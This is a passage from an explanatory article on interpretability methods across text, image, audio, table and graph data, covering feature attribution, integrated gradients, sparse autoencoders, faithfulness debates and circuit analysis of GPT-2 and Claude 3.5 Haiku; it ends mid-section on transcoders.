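# Choosing explanation methods by data type: text, images, audio, tables and graphs

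## The kinds of input and the kinds of explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It has a very large number of values, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts on many examples until the outputs are good. People write the training procedure but not the rules the finished network follows, and reading the parameters one by one reveals almost nothing. Explanation methods are techniques for finding out why a network produced a particular output. The research field around them is called interpretability or explainable AI.

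Surveys often sort explanation methods by data type, the kind of input a model reads. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), for example, treats tables, images and text separately. This sorting comes with a rough pairing of methods and data types. Circuit analysis, which traces the steps of a computation, is paired with text. Concept methods, which explain a prediction by properties a person can name, are paired with images and audio. Feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, is paired with tables and graphs. But the data type may not be what makes a method fit, because the model and the question tend to change along with it. Text and tables usually go into different kinds of model, and a loan applicant wants to know something different from an engineer.

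### Five data types

An input feature is one unit of the input, such as a word, a pixel, a table column or an edge in a graph. Some of these units mean something on their own. A column in a loan table has a heading such as "income", so a score attached to it already partly explains the model's output. Words are nearly as easy to interpret, although language models read tokens, which are sometimes only pieces of words. In a molecular graph, an atom or a bond means something to a chemist.

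Individual pixels are hard for people to interpret, and audio inputs are harder. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) collected 30,000 recordings of 60 people speaking the digits zero to nine. One of their networks took each recording as a waveform of 8,000 numbers, and another took it as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The explanations highlighted different areas of the spectrogram for different digits, but the researchers found it hard to connect those areas to phonemes, the speech sounds a listener would name.

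Many explanation methods compare a model's output with and without an input feature, so it also matters whether changing or removing that feature leaves a natural input. In text, replacing "Mary" with "John" leaves an ordinary sentence, but images have no such neutral edit. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. For a flatworm with some patches missing, the network's predictions included "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". It was wrong whether the squares covered the most or the least important parts of the picture, so it seems to have classified the pattern of squares.

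The same problem can occur in medicine. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". They found a similar distortion when they replaced words in text with a placeholder string and entries in tables with the column's average. Tables are easy to edit, but the edits can still produce unrealistic data, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 20 years in their current job. A small linear correction to the model's outputs removed part of the distortion in all three data types.

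There are few natural ways to edit single audio samples, but whole properties of a sound can be edited. Becker and colleagues rescaled the frequency axis of their spectrograms so that male voices roughly matched female ones and vice versa. Their gender classifier's accuracy fell to about 20%, so it now gave the opposite answer about four times in five.

Graphs are hard to edit for a different reason. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) point out that a small change to a molecule can easily violate valency, the rule for how many bonds an atom can form, so that the graph no longer represents a possible molecule. Many explanation methods for graphs also record only whether a bond exists, so they cannot distinguish a single bond from a double one, even though that difference determines which molecule the graph represents.

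The usual models also differ by data type. Text models are usually transformers, networks whose attention heads copy information between positions. Convolutional networks have long been the usual choice for images. They slide small filters across the picture, so they need one with no missing pixels. Many audio classifiers apply the same design to spectrograms. The standard choice for tables has been the tree ensemble, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are added together. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that neural networks typically struggled to match tree-based methods on ordinary classification and regression, although later designs have improved. The standard choice for graphs is the graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's representation using those of its neighbours.

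| Data type | One input feature | Meaningful alone? | Natural to change or remove? | Usual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Word or piece of a word | Mostly | Easy to swap; deleting can spoil the grammar | Transformer |
| Images | Pixel | No | No; a blanked patch looks like no photograph | Convolutional network or vision transformer |
| Audio | Waveform sample or spectrogram cell | No | Rarely, one at a time | Convolutional network or transformer |
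| Tables | Column | Yes | Easy, but the row may become impossible | Tree ensemble |
| Graphs | Node or edge | In molecules, to a chemist | Often not; a deleted bond may leave no valid molecule | Graph neural network |

The last column can invalidate an entry in the one before it. Jain and colleagues repeated their test on a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and handles them as a set. This let them leave patches out instead of painting them black, and the model mostly kept its original answer or chose something close, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The tumour classifier was also a vision transformer, but those experimenters painted the patches black. Whether a piece of an image can be removed depends on the image, the model and the experimenter's technique.

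### Four families of method

Researchers use attention-head tracing to find out where a transformer moved information. For each position in the text, an attention head computes weights over the positions it can attend to and copies over a mixture of the information there. The weights are easy to plot, but Sawant and Krejčí (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that the plot shows where information may have travelled, not what the information was or whether the output depended on it. To find that out, researchers need an experiment such as activation patching, in which they replace an internal value with its counterpart from a run on another input.

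Circuit analysis is for the larger question of how the model computed its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components or internal features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour over a whole collection of prompts. Others follow the computation behind a single output. Transformers suit both kinds of work because each layer adds its result to a running total instead of overwriting it:

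$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(attention output)} + \text{(feed-forward output)}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers that the model holds after layer $\ell$. Since the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what each component contributed.

A concept method tests whether a prediction relates to a property that people have a word for. The researcher has to supply the property or build it. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, built theirs from measurements. They called a three-second clip of music "bright" if the centre of mass of its frequencies was in the top quarter of the training clips, and "dark" if it was in the bottom quarter. A program then searched for the combinations of such tags that best separated clips that strongly activated a given neuron from clips that barely activated it. Other concept methods use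 example inputs to compute a concept activation vector, a direction inside the model that separates the examples from other inputs.

Feature attribution has the narrowest aim of the four, which is to score each input feature for its share in one prediction. LIME, one of the most popular techniques, switches parts of the input on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. The scores show which features mattered but not how the network used them. The method is quick and needs little computing power. Barez and colleagues note that analysing a model's internals takes researcher time and computing power, and slows iteration.

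### Gradients and reference inputs

Much of feature attribution starts from the gradient. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output, for instance its score for the label "dog", and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the input features. The saliency of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output would change if the feature changed slightly. Many saliency maps show only its size and drop the sign. Input times gradient multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

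$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense for a linear model. If $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient for feature $i$ is the weight $w_i$, and $w_ix_i$ is what that feature adds to the sum. A deep network is not linear, and its gradient describes how the output changes only close to the input.

The gradient and input times gradient can both be zero for an input that affected the output. For example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The output is 1 at $x = 2$ and would have been 0 at $x = 0$, so $x$ made a difference. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and input times gradient gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. Real networks have flat stretches like this wherever an internal unit has saturated.

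Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function as their counterexample and propose integrated gradients as the remedy. The user picks a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. The method then moves in a straight line from the reference to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

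For the example, with reference input 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 afterwards. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance $2 - 0$ gives 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the reference, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and the user can check whether that was enough by comparing the total of the scores with the difference in outputs.

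The scores depend on the reference input, which varies by data type. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture. For text, they set the lists of numbers that represent the words to zero, which corresponds to no actual text. For molecules, they zeroed the descriptions of the atoms and atom pairs. With a black reference, for example, the formula gives a pixel that is black in the real image a score of exactly zero, even if the network relied heavily on that pixel being dark.

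Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same reference. Consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with both references at 0. Integrated gradients gives the full score of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ determines the minimum all along the path from the reference to the input. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's added contribution over all orders of revealing the features, gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives new proofs from different sets of assumptions.

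### Directions and sparse autoencoders

The other families work on activations, the numbers a model computes at one of its layers for a given input. If a layer produces $d$ numbers, its activation $h$ is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction is also a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi$, and the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how far the activation extends along it. With two dimensions and $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ scores 5 and the activation $(4, -3)$ scores 0, although both have the same length. If inputs about dogs score high along some direction and other inputs do not, that direction may be how the model represents dogs.

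Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons by having several properties share the same neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. They take a similar view of the idea that directions are the right unit, because it works well in many cases but does not describe some known representations.

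A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for such directions without any labels. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what it learns, and $\sigma$ is typically a function that turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

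$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second sums the absolute values of the entries in $z$, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Counting the non-zero entries would be more direct, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it. A person or another model then names each learned feature from the inputs that activate it most. A related model, the transcoder, uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, which lets researchers link learned features across layers.

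The formulas apply to any network with activations, whatever its input, and their weaknesses carry over too. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values often share fewer than half of their features. A feature can also miss cases that fit its label. One for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Even a neat label on a learned feature is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing.

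### Faithful and convincing explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

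Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights explained how the model reached its answer. They also think perfect faithfulness is impossible, since any explanation simplifies, and would rather measure degrees of it.

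One common measurement is erasure, which involves removing the features that the explanation ranks highest and seeing how far the prediction falls. Becker and colleagues did this with their waveform network, which recognised digits with 92.5% accuracy. They set 1% of each recording's samples to zero. Accuracy dropped to 92% when they picked the samples at random, to 85% when they picked the loudest ones, and to 77% when they followed the explanation method's scores. The scores identified samples that the network relied on, though choosing the loudest samples produced about half the drop.

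Erasure can produce unnatural inputs, which distort the test. When Jain and colleagues applied it to LIME explanations of ResNet-50, the model's own explanations, those of another network and random ones all flipped the predictions at about the same rate. The black patches themselves caused the flips, so the test could not distinguish a good explanation from a worthless one. On the vision transformer, where patches were left out instead of blacked out, the model's own explanations did clearly better than the others. Other tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree with one another, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

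### The usual pairing and its rivals

The comparison above supports choosing an explanation method by data type. In tables and molecules, input features mean something on their own, so a score for each is a readable explanation. Individual features in images and audio lack that meaning, so someone has to group them into concepts first. Text has readable units that are easy to swap, so researchers can run the controlled comparisons that circuit analysis needs.

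The pairing of input types with explanation types is already a doubtful description of practice for audio. Das and Hitzler find that most audio explanations still score regions of the waveform or spectrogram, and that researchers developed concept methods mainly for images. The link between text and circuits may also be due more to the transformer than to the text, because circuit analysis benefits greatly from the transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Sawant and Krejčí add that LIME and the Shapley-based method SHAP can rank the same table's columns quite differently for two classifiers of similar accuracy.

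A rival view is that the choice of method should depend on the question and the audience. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for debugging and a first audit, and studying a model's internals only for problems such as detecting hidden intentions or proving that a capability is absent. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly argues that the balance between faithful and convincing explanations depends on the application. The audience can matter a lot for audio. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) objects to heat maps on spectrograms of heart sounds because clinicians aren't trained to read spectrograms, and offers diagrams of the murmur's shape instead. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) turns the highlighted part back into sound so that the user can hear it. However, there is little evidence from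 actual users for data types other than tables and images. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 35 studies used tables and 27 used images, compared with seven for graphs, four for text and one for audio.

The other option is to use one method for every data type. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network, and it was useful beyond images. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, it revealed that the name "charles" was a trigger for "yes or no". In the chemistry network, it gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. Using a single method also makes results easier to compare, but each data type needs a new reference input.

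These views lead to different predictions about applying a method to an unfamiliar data type. If the choice of method depends on the data type, circuit analysis of a table or a graph should reveal little that a simpler method would miss. If it depends on the question, circuit analysis should work wherever someone needs to know how the model computed its answer. If one method is enough for every data type, its explanations should stay faithful across them with only a change of reference input. The most informative cases are unusual pairings of data type and model, such as a transformer applied to tables, where the data type changes but the kind of model does not.

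## Text: tracing attention heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and about 117 million parameters, tiny by current standards. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct word, "Mary", which is the indirect object. The explanation names 26 attention heads and describes what most of them contribute. It became the founding example of circuit analysis in language models, and is now so well known that GPT-5 can list the main groups of heads, as an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows.

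The researchers chose this task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 does anything like this.

### What an attention head computes

From the running total that a transformer keeps for each word, an attention head computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update word $i$, the head compares that word's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every word $j$ up to and including $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention weights and the head's output are

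$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O v_j.$$

The weights for each word are positive and add up to 1. The matrix $W_O$ turns the mixture of values $v_j$ back into a full-length list, which the model adds to word $i$'s running total. If a head at the last word puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", then 60% of the mixture comes from Mary's value, and researchers say that the head "attends" to Mary. The queries and keys determine which words the head takes information from, and the values contain that information.

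### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers have often presented attention weights as explanations. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They mostly studied text classifiers with one attention layer near the end, built on the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The attention weights agreed poorly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving words out. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got almost the same prediction. They concluded that the original weights can't be relied on as the reason for the output if other weights would have done equally well.

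In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the poor agreement but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overridden the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. Film reviews in one of the datasets averaged 179 words, so many different weightings of those words can produce the same yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights can be one explanation without being the only one.

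They also tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On a news dataset, the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960. On hospital notes of patients with and without diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the learned attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It scored 0.753 on the diabetes notes, compared with 0.404 when all words counted equally, so the weights contained information about which words mattered.

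Other papers from that year reached intermediate conclusions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained classifiers and found them a noisy guide to importance. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) concluded that the weights are informative only where the model's prediction depends on attention, which is hard to check from a single attention map.

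Researchers can test what an attention head does by changing its output and measuring the effect on the prediction, rather than judging whether its weights look like reasons. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to names in the same way as the heads that promote the right answer but lower that answer's score, a difference that a plot of the attention weights would not have revealed.

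### Patching one sentence into another

The measure in these experiments is the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

The logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56 over 100,000 similar sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as general evidence that a name comes next, cancels out.

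Text suits this kind of experiment because a researcher can change one name and leave everything else the same. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" has the same length and grammar as the original, but the right answer is now "John". Every word has a counterpart in the same position, so a researcher can compare the activations from the two sentences position by position. To make this possible, the researchers used 15 sentence templates and only names, places and objects that GPT-2 reads as a single token. Few newspaper sentences could be paired this easily.

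Activation patching uses the pair as follows:

1. Run the model on the changed sentence and save the output of the heads under study.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite those heads' output with the saved values.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and see how far the logit difference has moved.

Wang and colleagues did this with four of GPT-2's 144 heads, all in the eighth and ninth layers. This changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

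Patching from other sentences showed what these heads pass on. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") moves the first "John" but keeps John as the repeated name. Patching from that sentence lowered the difference to −0.99. Putting new names in the same positions changes the repeated name but not its position, and patching from that sentence lowered the difference only to 2.45. The four heads therefore transmit both the position and the identity of the repeated name, but position has the larger effect.

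### Path patching

Activation patching captures every consequence of a change. A head in the eighth layer can influence all the heads after it, so a large effect doesn't show which of them it works through. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test a single connection, from a sender to a receiver. For the second sentence they used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. The procedure is:

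1. Run GPT-2 on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the three-name sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The feed-forward layers recompute.
3. Record the input that the receiver would now get. The other heads cannot react, so any change must have come from the sender without passing through them.
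4. Run the original sentence one last time, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver computes normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with its original value. A large drop means that the connection carried information that helped the model choose "Mary".

The researchers averaged the result over more than 200 sentence pairs for each connection.

### The groups of heads

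The resulting circuit resembles the simple rule. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others carry this information to the end of the sentence, and a final group copies the remaining name.

| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | That "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" stands |
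| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | The same position, by a longer route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Second "John" | A signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Last word | "Mary" | The name "Mary", which raises its score |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Last word | "Mary" | The opposite, which lowers its score |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Last word | Varies | Little, unless the name-movers are missing |

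Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the final running total. The three name-movers had the largest positive effect, and they attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed the model's representation of a name through a head's value and output matrices and converted the result into word scores. The same name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

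Next, the researchers made the name-movers' queries the receiver, because queries determine which tokens those heads attend to. This led them to the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), the same four heads whose patching reversed the answer. When they patched these connections, the name-movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers then made the S-inhibition heads' values the receiver, which led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads. The evidence for this step is weaker because they did not fully check how these heads encode a position, and some heads in both groups have blurry attention patterns.

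Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name-movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying. They suspect the model developed these backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this. If removing a component changes little, that does not prove the component was inactive.

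### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

The researchers tested the whole circuit by removing all the other heads while leaving the feed-forward layers in place. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the output's usual average. The researchers instead used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template. The average preserves the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not which name.

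The 26 heads kept a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They are 18% of the model's heads, but each stayed active only at the positions where it has a role, which left 1.1% of all head-position pairs active.

However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score, so matching the score can't show that a circuit is complete. For a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should deteriorate by a similar amount. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when a search program picked the sets to make the mismatch as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, most of the original effect. The circuit therefore leaves out some of the ways GPT-2 chooses the name.

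The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. The researchers inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause in examples like this one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" caused no such errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

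### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. Replacing outputs with those from one other sentence (resample ablation), rather than with an average, lowered it. They also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

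The score also depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which can hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that the score varied widely between sentences.

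Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task, not that the scores are meaningless. Zero ablation also destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the heads that compute this, whereas mean ablation supplies it. They showed the effect of this choice in a tiny transformer that ran a known program. One of its connections carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input, so it belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three automatic search methods found the correct circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

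On this reading, the 87% is the share of the preference for "Mary" over "John" that the 26 heads produce once the model has the information that a name comes next. The problem persists in newer work. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### Several circuits can fit one behaviour

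A more fundamental objection is that more than one circuit can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every sub-network, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly. On average, they could interpret each one as more than 500 different arrangements of logic gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

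These are toy models, and networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer alternatives. But Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on the name task. They had a program search for a small set of connections that could do the task, then search again with a penalty for reusing any. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and had only 96 in common. When either set was kept and all other connections were set to zero, GPT-2 still ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, though this is a looser test than matching the full logit difference.

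Chen and colleagues argue that this is different from backup heads, which take over only after damage. When they deleted either set from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, so both sets seem to matter in normal operation. The model failed without the first set even though more than nine-tenths of the second remained, so the sets are not independent spares either.

The objection resembles Jain and Wallace's argument about attention weights, and Chen and colleagues respond to it much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. Chen and colleagues still consider circuits meaningful, but as one workable mechanism among many. Méloux and colleagues add that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. If the aim is to understand the model, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out.

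Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer another reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, pointing to earlier studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. The claim that GPT-2 detects the repeated name and copies the other one may therefore be safer than the list of 26 heads. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

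Even the term "name circuit" may overstate how specific the circuit is to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as heads, overlapped heavily between tasks, and that removing one task's circuit hurt performance on other tasks as much as on its own.

### Circuit search in larger models

Wang and colleagues found the attention heads largely by hand. In larger models, programs do the search. Testing connections one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections, so most programs estimate each connection's effect from gradients, a shortcut called edge attribution patching.

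Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods. It covers the name task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. The benchmark scores a circuit $C$ of the full network $N$ by

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

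where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The program builds circuits of many sizes, and one of the benchmark's two measures is their average distance from 1, so 0 is the best result.

On the name task, the method that did best overall had an average distance of 0.03 in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Llama-3.1, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. It was less accurate on harder tasks in Llama-3.1, with distances of 0.14 on simple questions about colours and 0.22 on difficult school science questions. Up to the size of Llama-3.1, task difficulty was therefore a bigger obstacle than model size. GPT-2 fails nearly all the other tasks, so its results can't separate these two effects further.

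Later methods brought uneven gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful across samples. This cut the distance on the name task in Qwen-2.5 from 0.02 to 0.01, but the team's method reached only 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama-3.1.

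In 2026, researchers were applying circuit search to newer models of similar size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used it on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the behaviour. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) inferred the connections by regression from recorded activations, without interventions, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. On test networks with known circuits, their method was about as accurate as the intervention-based ones and needed much less computation. However, it does not directly optimise for reproducing the model's behaviour, so the circuit it finds may not do so.

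A good benchmark score means that a program found connections that reproduce the behaviour, but someone still has to work out what those connections do. Wang and colleagues' labels may not transfer even to the next model up, GPT-2 medium, where they found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer did not attend to the two names. In many larger models, groups of heads also share their keys and values, an arrangement that *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) describes, so patching one key can affect several heads at once. Partly because whole heads and neurons are hard to label, some researchers now build circuits from learned features instead.

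## Text: tracing how Claude plans a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that it had represented "rabbit" internally at the line break, before it wrote "His". They had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to begin the second line with no ending in mind and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

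Researchers could start from a simple rule for GPT-2's name task and look for attention heads that carried it out. Researchers had no such rule for the couplet, so they needed a method that could both suggest a mechanism and test it.

### From heads and neurons to transcoders

The companion paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), explains why they did not build the circuit from attention heads. A head is a large component with many unrelated roles across different texts, so a label that fits it on one task may be wrong on another.

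Neurons are much smaller. They are the individual units in a transformer's feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process the information at each position separately. But many neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which researchers usually attribute to superposition.

Sparse autoencoders can separate such mixtures into learned features, but they don't make it easy to follow a computation from one layer to the next. A typical learned feature combines many neurons, each of which responds non-linearly to its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that circuits built this way either become unmanageably large or fail to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general. They explored transcoders as a solution. A transcoder approximates the feed-forward layer, so researchers can trace the computation through its sparse features instead of through the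 neurons.

### Building the attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Let $x^\ell$ be the running total that the feed-forward part of layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^\ell$ that part's output. The transcoder computes feature activations $a^\ell$ and an imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of the output:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

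JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both a poor imitation and too many active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

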